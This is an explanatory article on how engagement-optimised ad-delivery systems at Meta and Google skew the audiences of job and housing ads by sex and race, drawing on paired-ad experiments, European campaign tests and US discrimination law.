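# How ad-delivery systems built for engagement skew job and housing ads

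## What does an ad-delivery system maximise?

Ad delivery is the process by which an online platform decides which people see an advertisement. An employer who needs warehouse staff might pay Facebook to show a job ad to every adult within 15 miles of the site. Perhaps 300,000 people fit that description, but the budget covers only 15,000 of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, picks those people one at a time without the employer's input, using software that predicts how each person would respond to the ad.

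### Targeting and delivery

The employer chooses who is eligible to see the warehouse ad, which is called targeting, and Meta chooses which of those people actually see it, which is called delivery. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that researchers and journalists had spent years on targeting but had given delivery little attention, largely because nobody outside a platform has its data. Employers now have little control over the targeting of job ads in the United States. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules, they must include all genders and all ages from 18 up, and must set a radius of at least 15 miles, so the warehouse company could hardly have targeted its ad more narrowly.

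The eligible audience is everyone who fits the targeting and uses the platform. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice uses a stricter working definition, which includes only people who fit the targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

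Platforms measure ad delivery in impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, while reach is the number of different people who saw it. Ten thousand impressions can mean 10,000 people who saw the ad once, or 2,000 people who saw it five times. The difference matters a lot for a job ad, because a fifth showing does little for someone who has already read it and nothing for people who haven't seen it.

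### One auction, step by step

When someone scrolls through Facebook or Instagram, the platform holds an auction for each ad space that comes up. The software first gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person, as Instagram explains on a help page. These include the warehouse ad, along with ads for running shoes, a bank and a phone game.

The warehouse company sets a budget, and perhaps how much a click is worth to it, and Meta's software then bids in the auction on its behalf. Meta's developer guide, *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads*, describes this as "bidding high when the impression is likely to work for your goals" and low when it is not. Platforms may also spread a budget over the length of the campaign, as Ali and colleagues note, and they sometimes disregard a bid from an advertiser who has just won an auction to show the same person an ad.

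The software judges whether an impression is "likely to work" by computing an estimated action rate, which is how likely it predicts this person is to take the action the advertiser pays for, such as clicking through to the application page. According to Instagram, the models behind the estimate may use the person's activity on and off Meta's services. A separate quality score rates the ad itself and falls when, for instance, people hide the ad or its wording is sensational.

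The software then combines these numbers into a total value for each ad, by a formula that Imana and colleagues give as:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad with the highest total value gets the space.

The multiplication at the front gives an expected payment. If a click is worth $2 to the warehouse company, and one in a hundred showings to people like this one leads to a click, a single showing is worth 2 cents. A rival with a much lower bid can beat that if its ad is more likely to draw a click. The auction in the table is invented, because Meta publishes neither real scores nor the units of its quality score. It has two advertisers and two neighbours, A and B, both adults who live within 15 miles of the warehouse.

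| Person | Ad | Bid per click | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warehouse job | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0¢ | 0.4¢ | 2.4¢ |
| A | Running shoes | $0.80 | 4% | 3.2¢ | 0.3¢ | **3.5¢** |
| B | Warehouse job | $2.00 | 3% | 6.0¢ | 0.4¢ | **6.4¢** |
| B | Running shoes | $0.80 | 2% | 1.6¢ | 0.3¢ | 1.9¢ |

Neighbour A sees the shoe ad, although the shoe seller bid less than half as much as the employer. Neighbour B sees the job ad. The employer bid the same $2 for a click from either neighbour and wanted to reach both, so the different results come from the predictions alone.

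Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula, including the bid, and Imana and colleagues report that the advertiser has access to none of them. In the United States, under the 2022 settlement, Meta also adjusts the bids on housing ads to narrow demographic gaps in who sees them. It has chosen to do the same for job and credit ads.

Other companies also use this kind of auction, which Meta did not invent. Google uses bids, campaign goals and quality score to rank the ads it places on other companies' websites, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

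### The choice of objective

The advertiser chooses what counts as an "action". Ali and colleagues describe the objectives that Facebook offered at the time of their experiments: awareness (as many views as possible), consideration (clicks and other engagement) and conversion (sales that follow from a click). Meta's *Bidding overview* now gives a longer list, including link clicks, visits to a web page, app installs, video views, conversations by message and sales leads. "Post engagement" covers likes, comments, shares and photo tags.

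Meta uses the chosen goal "to decide which people get your ad", according to the same document. If the goal is app installs, the ad goes to people who are more likely to install the app. If the goal is clicks, it goes to people who are more likely to click, who may or may not be likely to buy.

Employers choose from the same list of goals as other advertisers. They can ask for conversions and define a conversion as a completed application form, which is closer to a hire than a click is. But clicks are an ordinary choice, and Meta's sample code for setting up an employment campaign sets the objective to link clicks. No goal on the list concerns how views are divided between men and women, or between any other groups.

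The objective is general-purpose in the sense that the advertiser names an event and the platform ranks people by how likely they are to produce it, whether the ad is for trainers or a warehouse job. "Engagement objective" is a convenient name for this instruction to maximise predicted responses. Instagram presents the arrangement as good for both sides, since businesses get responses and people get more relevant ads.

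When an advertiser asks only for views, the system has no click to predict, so the estimate should matter much less. But the warehouse ad still has to compete for each person's attention with advertisers who want clicks and sales, and some people cost more to reach because many advertisers want them. A small budget may never be enough to reach those people.

### How delivery works in 2026

The formula fits on one line, but the predictions it uses now come from some of the largest machine-learning models in commercial use. Meta's engineers have described these models in some detail.

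Tens of millions of ads are candidates at any moment, too many to score in full while someone waits for a page to load. Meta therefore makes a first cut with Andromeda, a system it introduced in December 2024 and describes as a personalised retrieval engine that reduces the tens of millions to a few thousand ads relevant to the person. The warehouse company's ad can drop out for a given person at this stage, before the larger ranking models have scored it.

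Those larger models then rank the remaining ads. Meta improves them using GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which is a foundation model, meaning a very large general model, used mainly to improve smaller ones. Meta trains GEM on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts, and on attributes of the user and the ad, including age and location (Meta, 2025). Meta then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of models that serve users directly. *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (Meta, 2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM rose fourfold in twelve months, and that training runs on several thousand of the newest chips.

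Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (August 2026) is the most telling account of what ad delivery has in common across different kinds of ads. It describes a two-stage design. In the first stage, a model condenses up to thousands of a person's past clicks, views and purchases into a stored set of numbers. Meta deliberately keeps information about ads out of this stage so that the stored numbers do not depend on any particular ad. In the second stage, a faster model combines these numbers with each candidate ad and produces the ranking. The system therefore uses the same stored numbers for the shoe ad and the warehouse ad, and only the second stage takes account of which ad it is scoring. Meta considers this a strength and writes that the design can extend to any ad-ranking task with minimal adaptation.

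The need for speed used to limit how large a ranking model could be. In March, Meta (2026) described the Adaptive Ranking Model, which gets around this limit and has run on Instagram since the last quarter of 2025. It allows for about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and still returns a result in about a tenth of a second. It saves time partly by computing the signals about a person once per request instead of once for every ad.

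Meta measures the success of these systems in clicks and conversions. For the Adaptive Ranking Model, it reports 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate among the users who got it. For the two-stage design, together with other improvements to its models, it reports 6% more conversions on Instagram, and 3% more conversions and 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. These gains are large for a business of this size, and are what one would expect from engineers told to raise predicted response. Neither post breaks the figures down by type of ad or group of people, so a reader can't tell whether job ads gained, or who saw more of them.

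Over the same years, Meta has taken over much of what advertisers used to do for themselves. In its Advantage+ campaigns, software chooses the audience, where the ad appears and how the budget is divided. According to the trade publication PPC Land, whatever an advertiser enters about its audience becomes a suggestion. If an advertiser asks for people aged 25 to 35, the upper limit stays at 65 and the software may choose people of any age below that. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* lists the limits that still apply: location, minimum age, language and any lists of people to exclude. For a new campaign with ordinary settings, the automated audience is on unless the advertiser turns it off.

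PPC Land puts revenue from these campaigns at an annual rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024. At that rate, they brought in nearly a third of Meta's $59.36 billion in advertising revenue that quarter. In June, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that advertisers would soon need to supply only context and guidance.

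Meta tells developers in *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* that it is rolling out the automated audience to housing and job ads too. The warehouse company gives up less control than a shoe seller does, because the rules on job ads had already removed most of its targeting options. The company still chooses a location, a budget, an event to pay for, and the words and picture in the ad.

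### Why jobs and homes are a special case

Missing the shoe ad matters very little, but someone who never sees the warehouse ad may miss out on a job and has no way of knowing it. A rejected applicant can at least ask for reasons or find out who got the post. The employer is not much better placed to notice, since Facebook gave advertisers no breakdown of their audience by race when Ali and colleagues ran their experiments. People do hear of vacancies in other ways, and one unseen ad will rarely decide a career. But the system makes the same kind of prediction for the next employer's ad, from much the same history of clicks, so the same people can miss out repeatedly.

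The law also treats job and housing ads differently from most others. US statutes forbid discrimination in employment, housing and credit based on protected attributes, including race, sex and religion, and the ban covers advertising. A shoe company is therefore generally free to advertise only to men, but an employer or landlord is not. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook under one of these statutes, the Fair Housing Act, accusing the company of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations through its advertising platform.

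Intentional discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A landlord who removed Black users from the audience for a housing ad would be guilty of it. In 2016, ProPublica reporters managed to run housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity".

Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. European law calls this indirect discrimination. The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. Far fewer Black workers than white workers had one, and the company could not show that the diploma was relevant to the work. The Court held the requirement unlawful regardless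 of the company's intent.

The warehouse employer asked for its ad to be shown to every adult in the area, so its targeting was neutral. Ali and colleagues found that job and housing ads with neutral targeting can still reach audiences heavily skewed towards one sex or race. If that happened to the warehouse ad, a complaint against the employer would most naturally allege disparate impact, and the employer could fairly reply that the practice that caused it was Meta's.

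## Do job and housing ads reach skewed audiences when the advertiser asks for none?

In 2019, researchers who bought their own ads on Facebook showed that job and housing ads there reach skewed audiences even when the advertiser doesn't ask for them. Skew here means a difference between the people who see an ad and a stated comparison group, such as everyone eligible to see it or the people who saw a different ad. Earlier researchers had found skew in Google's ads, but they looked only at ads that other people had placed, so they could not tell whether the platform was responsible or an advertiser had asked for it.

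### Suspicions before 2019

In 2012, a Google search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold access to public records but had no arrest record under that name. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013), a Harvard researcher, searched for 2,184 full names of real people on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads supplied by Google. She took the first names from earlier research on birth records, using some given mostly to Black babies (DeShawn, Latoya) and others given mostly to white babies (Jill, Brad).

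On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads for the Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for the white-identifying names. On Google, 92% of the company's ads for the Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for the white-identifying names. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, which drew "arrest" ads 81% of the time on Reuters.

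Sweeney could not determine why arrest ads appeared more often for Black-sounding names. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more of them for those names. Or it might have supplied the same versions of its ad for every name, and people might have clicked on the arrest version more often when the name sounded Black. Google's software showed an advertiser's versions equally often at first and then favoured whichever got more clicks, so it would have shown the arrest version more for those names. Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they gave Google the same text for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, clicks are the likelier cause, but she had no way to check.

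Her study also concerned whose name an ad appeared beside, not who saw it. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, came closer to the question of job ads. They built AdFisher, a program that runs many automated browsers posing as people. In May 2014 they set 500 of these browsers to "male" on Google's ad settings page and 500 to "female". All 1,000 visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected the ads Google placed on the *Times of India* site.

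Ads for a coaching service that promised "$200k+" executive jobs appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. For the more common of the service's two ads, the gap remains even when each simulated user is counted once. That ad reached 402 simulated men and 60 simulated women.

The result is striking but fragile. It was the only statistically significant one among five experiments on gender, and it rested almost entirely on ads for one coaching service. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the same ads appeared 48 times, all to simulated men, but that was too few to draw a conclusion. Google's rules also allowed advertisers to show different ads to men and women. Because the researchers could see only what appeared in the browser, they couldn't tell whether the coaching service had asked for men, or had asked for everyone and Google's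 software had predicted that men were likelier to click.

### Running ads in pairs

Ali and colleagues bought Facebook ads themselves, so they knew exactly what targeting the advertiser had chosen. Lambrecht and colleagues, whom they cite, had already done the same with an ad for science careers, which reached more men than women.

Knowing the targeting isn't enough to explain the skew, though. Suppose 60% of the people shown the warehouse company's ad are men. More men than women may have been on Facebook that afternoon, or a cosmetics company may have been bidding heavily for women that day. Either could produce the 60% even if Facebook's software didn't use the ad's content to choose who saw it.

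To isolate the platform's role, researchers ran two or more ads at the same time, with the same eligible audience, budget and bidding settings, and varied only the ads' words, pictures and linked pages. Imana and colleagues, who later built on this paired-ad design, credit Ali and colleagues with developing it. If more men are online that afternoon, or a rival advertiser is bidding up the price of reaching women, both ads are affected. Their audiences should therefore be much alike, even if neither is half male. If the audiences differ by more than chance allows, the difference must come from how the platform handled the ads' content.

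The researchers asked Facebook for link clicks. They typically set a budget of $20 a day and spent a little over $8,500 in total. They measured reach rather than impressions. Facebook reported how many men and women each ad reached, based on what users had entered in their profiles. Up to 1% of users had no listed gender, and the researchers left them out.

### Inferring race from location

Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, but it did report their region, and Ali and colleagues found a way to use region as a proxy for race.

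North Carolina publishes its voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race, and often a phone number. Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of people and show ads only to those on it. The researchers used the voter records to build lists in which all the voters from one part of the state were white and all those from another part were Black. They divided the state by television market area because Facebook reports locations in those units.

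| List | Voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white | 400,000 Black |
| B | 400,000 Black | 400,000 white |
| C | 900,002 white | 892,097 Black |

Suppose an ad goes to list A, where everyone from Raleigh is white and everyone from Charlotte is Black. If Facebook reports that the ad reached 300 people around Raleigh and 700 around Charlotte, then it reached about 300 white people and 700 Black people.

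But people in Charlotte might be more interested in the ad, whatever their race. List B controls for this by swapping the regions. If location alone explains the 700, the same ad targeted at list B will again reach 700 people in Charlotte, all of them white this time. Over the two runs the ad will have reached 1,000 people of each race, so the apparent racial skew disappears, whereas a real one would still show in the combined totals.

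Only the housing ads had this protection. The job ads went only to list C, which has no mirror image, so a regional difference in interest could look like a racial one. The figures for sex are more reliable because they don't depend on location.

The method is also somewhat noisy. About 10% of the people reached were outside all the chosen areas, and the researchers could not assign them a race. A white voter who had moved from Raleigh to Charlotte would count as Black. Such errors affect every ad in much the same way and would tend to make a real gap look smaller. At Facebook's request, the researchers labeled their racial figures as estimates.

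The researchers also tested the method on a harmless subject, targeting list C with three ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 80% white for the country music ad, 13% for the hip-hop ad and 45% for the ad for a general top 30. These results are roughly what people would expect, which is some reassurance that the method works.

### Ruling out luck

Two identical ads will rarely reach exactly the same proportion of men, so the researchers needed to know how large a gap chance could produce. They used a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

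z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people the two ads reached, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in each group, and p is the share of men in both groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance alone would produce, and z is the observed gap divided by that typical gap.

Suppose two ads reach 1,000 people each, and men make up 60% of one audience and 50% of the other. The combined share is 55%, so p(1 − p) is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Multiplying by 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 gives 0.000495, and the square root of that is about 0.022. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.2 percentage points. The observed gap is 10 points, so z is about 4.5.

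Ali and colleagues required a z of at least 2.576, which would occur by chance in one comparison in 100. A z of 4.5 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000. With only 100 people per ad, the same 60% and 50% would give a z of 1.4, which is too low to rule out chance.

Eleven kinds of job ad make 55 possible pairs, and with that many comparisons a one-in-a-hundred fluke becomes fairly likely. The researchers therefore made the test 55 times stricter for the job ads, so a difference needed a z-score of about 3.7 to count as significant. Most pairs still met that threshold, both for sex and for race.

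### The job ads

The eleven occupations were doctor, lawyer, artificial intelligence developer, nurse, preschool teacher, secretary, supermarket clerk, restaurant cashier, taxi driver, janitor and lumberjack. Each ad was worded to suit the job and linked to the matching category on a real job site. The taxi ad, for example, invited people to "Begin your career as a taxi driver or a chauffeur".

The picture in an ad might itself attract one group, so the researchers made five versions for each job, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same voter list, bidding settings and goal.

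With the five versions combined, the audience for the lumber ads was over 90% men and over 70% white. The audience for the supermarket ads was 85% women. The audience for the janitor ads was over 65% women and over 75% Black, and the audience for the taxi ads was 75% Black.

These figures are hard to explain without Facebook's software. The lumber ads and the supermarket ads drew on the same people on the same day, but men made up nine-tenths of the audience for the lumber ads and about a seventh for the supermarket ads. Competition from other advertisers might make women more expensive to reach, but that would push every ad towards men, and the supermarket ads reached mostly women.

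The racial figures call for more caution because there was no mirror-image list. People around Raleigh and Wilmington may be more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, and some of the 70% could reflect that. But the lumber audience was less than 30% Black, while the taxi audience was 75% Black. Regional differences could explain that gap only if people in these cities, all in the same state, had very different job interests, and nothing in the study suggests they do.

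Some of this skew may reflect who would want or qualify for each job. That can't explain all of it, because University of Southern California researchers later found sex skew between ads for jobs that required the same qualifications, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021).

### The housing ads

For housing, the researchers varied whether the home was for rent or for sale, and whether it was a cheap one in need of repair or a luxury one. Each ad linked to real listings in North Carolina. They also ran a baseline ad with generic text, unrelated to housing, that linked to Google's home page. Every ad ran for 12 hours, once to list A and once to list B.

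The audiences ranged from 51% Black, for cheap houses for sale, to over 72% Black, for luxury rentals. There was little difference between men and women.

The generic ad, which had no housing content, also reached an audience that was about 72% Black, so the luxury rentals' 72% doesn't by itself show that Facebook steered them towards Black users. The lists were half Black and half white, but the researchers suggest some ordinary reasons why an audience might differ from that split. For instance, Facebook may have recognised more of the Black voters on the lists, or the two groups may have used the site at different times of day.

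Against that baseline, the audience for luxury rentals was hardly skewed, but the audience for cheap houses, which had looked balanced, was skewed toward white users. For every 100 Black users, the generic ad reached about 39 white users and the ad for cheap houses reached about 96, roughly two and a half times as many. If anyone lost out, it was Black users who might have wanted to buy a cheap house.

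The generic ad is an imperfect baseline too. The general list of albums was also meant to be neutral, and it reached 55% Black users, although it ran separately and with a different list of voters. Even an ad that only links to Google has some content, and Facebook's software will predict a response to it. The comparison between the housing ads doesn't depend on the generic ad, and the housing ads ran together. The share of Black users differed by about 21 percentage points between the ads for cheap houses and those for luxury rentals, with the regions reversed to remove the effect of location. The study can't separate the effects of the price, the choice between renting and buying, and the picture.

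### Real vacancies in Europe and beyond

Campaign groups in Europe have since run simpler tests with real vacancies and ordinary audiences. These tests help check whether the finding from a single study in one country was a fluke or reflected a quirk of uploaded voter lists.

In *Automated discrimination*, the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch describes placing job ads on Facebook and Google in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. The ads were for machine learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, child care workers, legal counsels and nurses, and linked to real job offers on Indeed. The group targeted the ads only by geographical area, which is compulsory. All the ads used the masculine form of the job title, so grammar alone could not explain a difference between their audiences.

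In Germany, Facebook showed the truck-driving ad to 4,864 men and 386 women. At exactly the same time, it showed the child care ad to 258 men and 6,456 women. The difference in gender makeup between the two audiences has a z-score of nearly 100 in the test above.

Global Witness, a campaign group, ran its first test in the UK in 2021. It placed ads for real jobs as mechanics, nursery nurses, pilots and psychologists, and let Facebook choose the audience. The law firm RPC notes in *NGO submits complaints on allegedly discriminatory algorithms for job ads* that the goal was link clicks, as in the American study. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". That is a fair description of how delivery works, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

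Two years later the group repeated the exercise in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India, South Africa and the UK. For France and the Netherlands, Global Witness specified only that the ads should go to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there (*New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm*, 2023). The Dutch test used nine gender-neutral ads for jobs listed on Indeed and ran from 22 March to 23 April, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, reports that across the six countries men made up 90.9% of those who saw the mechanic ads, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads.

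The table shows results for individual countries from both groups. Some of the percentages for men are calculated from original figures for women.

| Country | Job | Men among those who saw the ad | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Mechanic | 96% | Global Witness |
| UK | Pilot | 75% | Global Witness |
| UK | Psychologist | 23% | Global Witness |
| UK | Nursery nurse | 5% | Global Witness |
| Germany | Truck driver | 93% | AlgorithmWatch |
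| Germany | Child care worker | 4% | AlgorithmWatch |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% | Global Witness |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 3% | Global Witness |
| France | Psychologist | 12% | Global Witness |
| India | Psychologist | 61% | Global Witness |

The psychologist ad leaned towards women in Europe and South Africa but towards men in India, and the pilot ad was closer to balanced in South Africa than elsewhere. The Indian figure comes from press coverage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes. Predictions based on how people in each country respond to ads might produce these differences, whereas a fixed list of men's and women's jobs in Facebook's software would not. However, one ad per country is weak evidence for that explanation.

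Global Witness controlled its tests less tightly than Ali and colleagues did. Its 2023 ads ran for two days at a time over several weeks, so two ads may have met different competition. Ordinary changes in competition from week to week would not produce a gap as large as 96% versus 5% men, which would be statistically significant even if each ad had reached only 20 people. Such changes are a greater concern for moderate results, such as the 75% for pilots.

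Global Witness also looked at an ad it had not placed, for jobs at Facebook itself in the UK. In 2019, Facebook's public ad library showed that only 3% of the people who saw the ad were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of Facebook's British users were in that age group. Outsiders could not see what targeting Facebook had chosen, so they could not tell whether the skew came from the targeting or from the delivery system.

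AlgorithmWatch's test on Google came closest to finding no skew. The ad most shown to men and the ad most shown to women never differed by more than 20 percentage points. The pattern was also inconsistent. In Germany, the truck-driving ad was the one shown most to women. But Google required AlgorithmWatch to set its own price per click, while Facebook chose the bids automatically, so AlgorithmWatch warns against comparing the two. It is therefore unclear whether Google's system skews job ads less or the manual bids limited the skew.

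### The findings in 2026

The original American figures for job ads are out of date because Meta now adjusts who sees these ads. The lumber ad in North Carolina reached an audience that was 90% men in 2019, but it might reach a quite different audience today. Imana and colleagues used paired ads to test how well Meta's adjustment works.

The findings have held up better outside the US. The settlement behind the adjustment covers only US users, as Global Witness pointed out in 2023. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted that Global Witness's research was enough to presume indirect discrimination, according to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

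The European tests all predate Andromeda and GEM, the models that Meta has brought into ad delivery since the end of 2024, so today's percentages can't be inferred from a test run in 2021 or 2023. Better predictions could widen a skew by detecting finer differences between groups, or narrow it by identifying individual women who want to drive trucks. But the newer models still rank people by predicted response, so there is little reason to expect the skew to have vanished where Meta does not correct for it.

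The evidence for skew by sex is much stronger than the evidence for skew by race. Three separate organisations found large differences in ad delivery between men and women, in several countries and with different kinds of audience. The racial figures above come from one American state, because few places publish voters' race, and AlgorithmWatch could not test for racial skew in Europe. The lack of demographic data is still a problem for researchers, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to reduce skew in ad delivery without such data.

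### From test ads to ads in general

The lumber ads reached thousands of people, enough to rule out luck as the cause of the skew. But the study covered eleven occupations, with wording and pictures that the researchers chose, so it provides limited evidence about job ads in general. Ali and colleagues write that the skew in their own lumberjack ads may not hold for all lumberjack ads.

The choice of occupations probably makes the skew look larger than it is on average. Global Witness deliberately included jobs historically seen as men's or women's work, which is sensible for testing whether skew exists. A random selection of vacancies would include many jobs in accounting and customer service, and the typical gap would presumably be smaller.

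The American test ads ran for a day or less on small budgets, and the same study found that the budget alone can change the proportion of men who see an ad. A national employer that spends thousands of dollars over a month might therefore reach a different mix of people. So might an employer that pays for completed applications instead of clicks, because Facebook would then predict who will apply rather than who will click. None of these tests followed people from the ad to an application or a job offer, so they don't show how many women or Black workers missed out on a job because they didn't see an ad.

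Small tests are much better at showing that skewed delivery can happen than at showing how common it is. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part in discrimination. A few clear cases of skewed delivery are enough to answer that claim.

Measuring how common the skew is would require a random sample of real job and housing ads, with records of who saw each one. Facebook has those records, but Ali and colleagues judged that what it published at the time was not enough for outside researchers to do this work. They called for more openness about delivery figures for these ads.

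## Which steps in delivery produce the skew?

Under the auction formula, an ad can reach fewer people in a group because rival advertisers bid more for them, because the platform's software predicts they will click less, or because the software does not yet have enough data on how they respond. Researchers have found evidence for all three causes, mostly by changing one thing about an ad and keeping the rest the same.

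### Competition from other advertisers

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), the marketing professors Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). Its ad read "Information about STEM careers" and had a picture representing those fields. They ran the ad on Facebook as a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, with all men and women aged 18 or over eligible to see it. The website offered up to 20 cents a click. In 29 countries the ad had not reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its offer there to at most 60 cents.

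Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2 million, so 56% of the impressions went to men.

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
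| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in people reached was wider than the gap in impressions.

Women clicked more often than men in every age group, so the gap doesn't appear to come from Facebook's software detecting less interest among women. Women weren't harder to find on Facebook either, since they made up 54% of its American users and were more active than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the software had picked up local attitudes to women's work by comparing the results with World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality in each country. Neither these measures nor the country's wealth explained the gap.

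Price was the remaining possible explanation. Facebook suggested a bid to advertisers for each group of users. These bids averaged 45 cents a click and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was larger at the ages where the ad missed the most women. It was roughly 13 cents at ages 25 to 34, though that estimate is imprecise, and 10 cents at 35 to 44.

Ads shown to women probably cost more because women do much of the household shopping. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data from an online retailer of goods like coat racks and picture frames, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did to put something in their shopping carts. A retailer like that can afford to outbid a careers website for a woman's attention, and the careers ad then goes to a man instead, even if nobody involved has any view about women in science.

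This explanation could still hold even though the website paid almost exactly the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents. The website had set the same maximum bid for everyone, and an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. If it lost the expensive auctions for women, its bill would not include those prices.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not observe how Facebook's ad algorithm worked. The click rates may also overstate how interested women in general were in the ad. If women cost more to reach, the ad would win auctions mainly for those Facebook considered especially likely to click. In a survey of 152 Americans, men and women said they were about equally likely to click on the ad, but even equal interest would not lead the software to favour men.

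Three other platforms in the United States also showed the same ad to men more often than to women. Google's display network showed it 38,000 times to men and 26,817 times to women, and Twitter showed it 66,243 times to men and 52,363 times to women. The gap was proportionally much larger on Instagram, at 9,595 to 1,560. Instagram was also the only platform where men were known to click more often than women. A click there cost $1.74 from a woman and 95 cents from a man, so price and predicted response may both have favoured men.

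Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly by changing only the budget. They ran several copies of one ad at each of six daily limits ($1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50). Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The pattern appeared whether they targeted all American users or lists of random phone numbers.

With $50 a day, the ad could win more auctions for people whom many advertisers want to reach, and the make-up of its audience was close to that of Facebook's American users, 46% of whom were men. The ad's content can't explain the change, because the ad was identical throughout. Price may not explain all of it, because a larger budget also gives the software more responses to learn from.

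This kind of skew would be hard to spot by reading the software. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a regulator who inspected the code behind the STEM ad would probably have found only an attempt to keep the advertiser's costs down.

### Predictions about the ad itself

Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad, both open to all American adults. The bodybuilding audience was over 75% men on average, and the cosmetics audience was over 90% women. Competition can't explain this difference, because the ads had the same budget and ran at the same time.

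To find out which part of the ads caused the skew, the researchers reduced the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads to a link and a blank white image. Men made up 48% of the audience for the bare bodybuilding ad and 40% for the bare cosmetics ad. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew, with or without the words.

The skew could arise in two ways. Facebook might show a new ad to a mixed group, record that men click on the bodybuilding picture more than women do, and then show the ad to more men. Or its software might analyse the picture and predict who will respond before anyone has seen it. The skew was there from the start of each ad's run, which favours the second explanation.

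After the ads had run for about six and a half hours, the researchers swapped their pictures, so the bodybuilding ad showed the cosmetics picture and the cosmetics ad showed the bodybuilding one. Within an hour, the two ads had almost completely swapped audiences. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so clicks are unlikely to have caused such a fast reversal.

The strongest evidence comes from ads with pictures that people could not see. Ali and colleagues took five pictures that they expected to interest men and five that they expected to interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. On Facebook the copies looked like plain white squares, which the researchers confirmed by sending the ads to themselves. The files still contained all the picture data, so software could in principle still read the pictures.

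The researchers ran the visible pictures, the near-transparent copies and five truly blank squares at the same time, with the same words and link. When the ads targeted all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the near-transparent "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones, a gap far too large for chance (z-score above 10). When the researchers used their phone-number lists instead, the gap was smaller, at about 43% men against 39%, but still statistically significant. In both runs, they found no significant difference between the audience for a near-transparent picture and the audience for its visible version.

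The hidden pictures all looked like white squares to viewers, who had no reason to react to them differently. Software that read the files must have caused the difference in delivery. How that software works is still unclear, but the researchers suggest it may have picked up faint traces of the picture after Facebook placed it on a white background.

The researchers ran this test with ads set to maximize reach instead of clicks, because when they asked for clicks, Facebook raised the contrast of the pictures and made them visible. The content of an ad therefore affected delivery even when the advertiser had not asked for clicks. According to Facebook's documentation at the time, each ad's score depended partly on how interesting a particular user would find it, which may be how the picture affected delivery.

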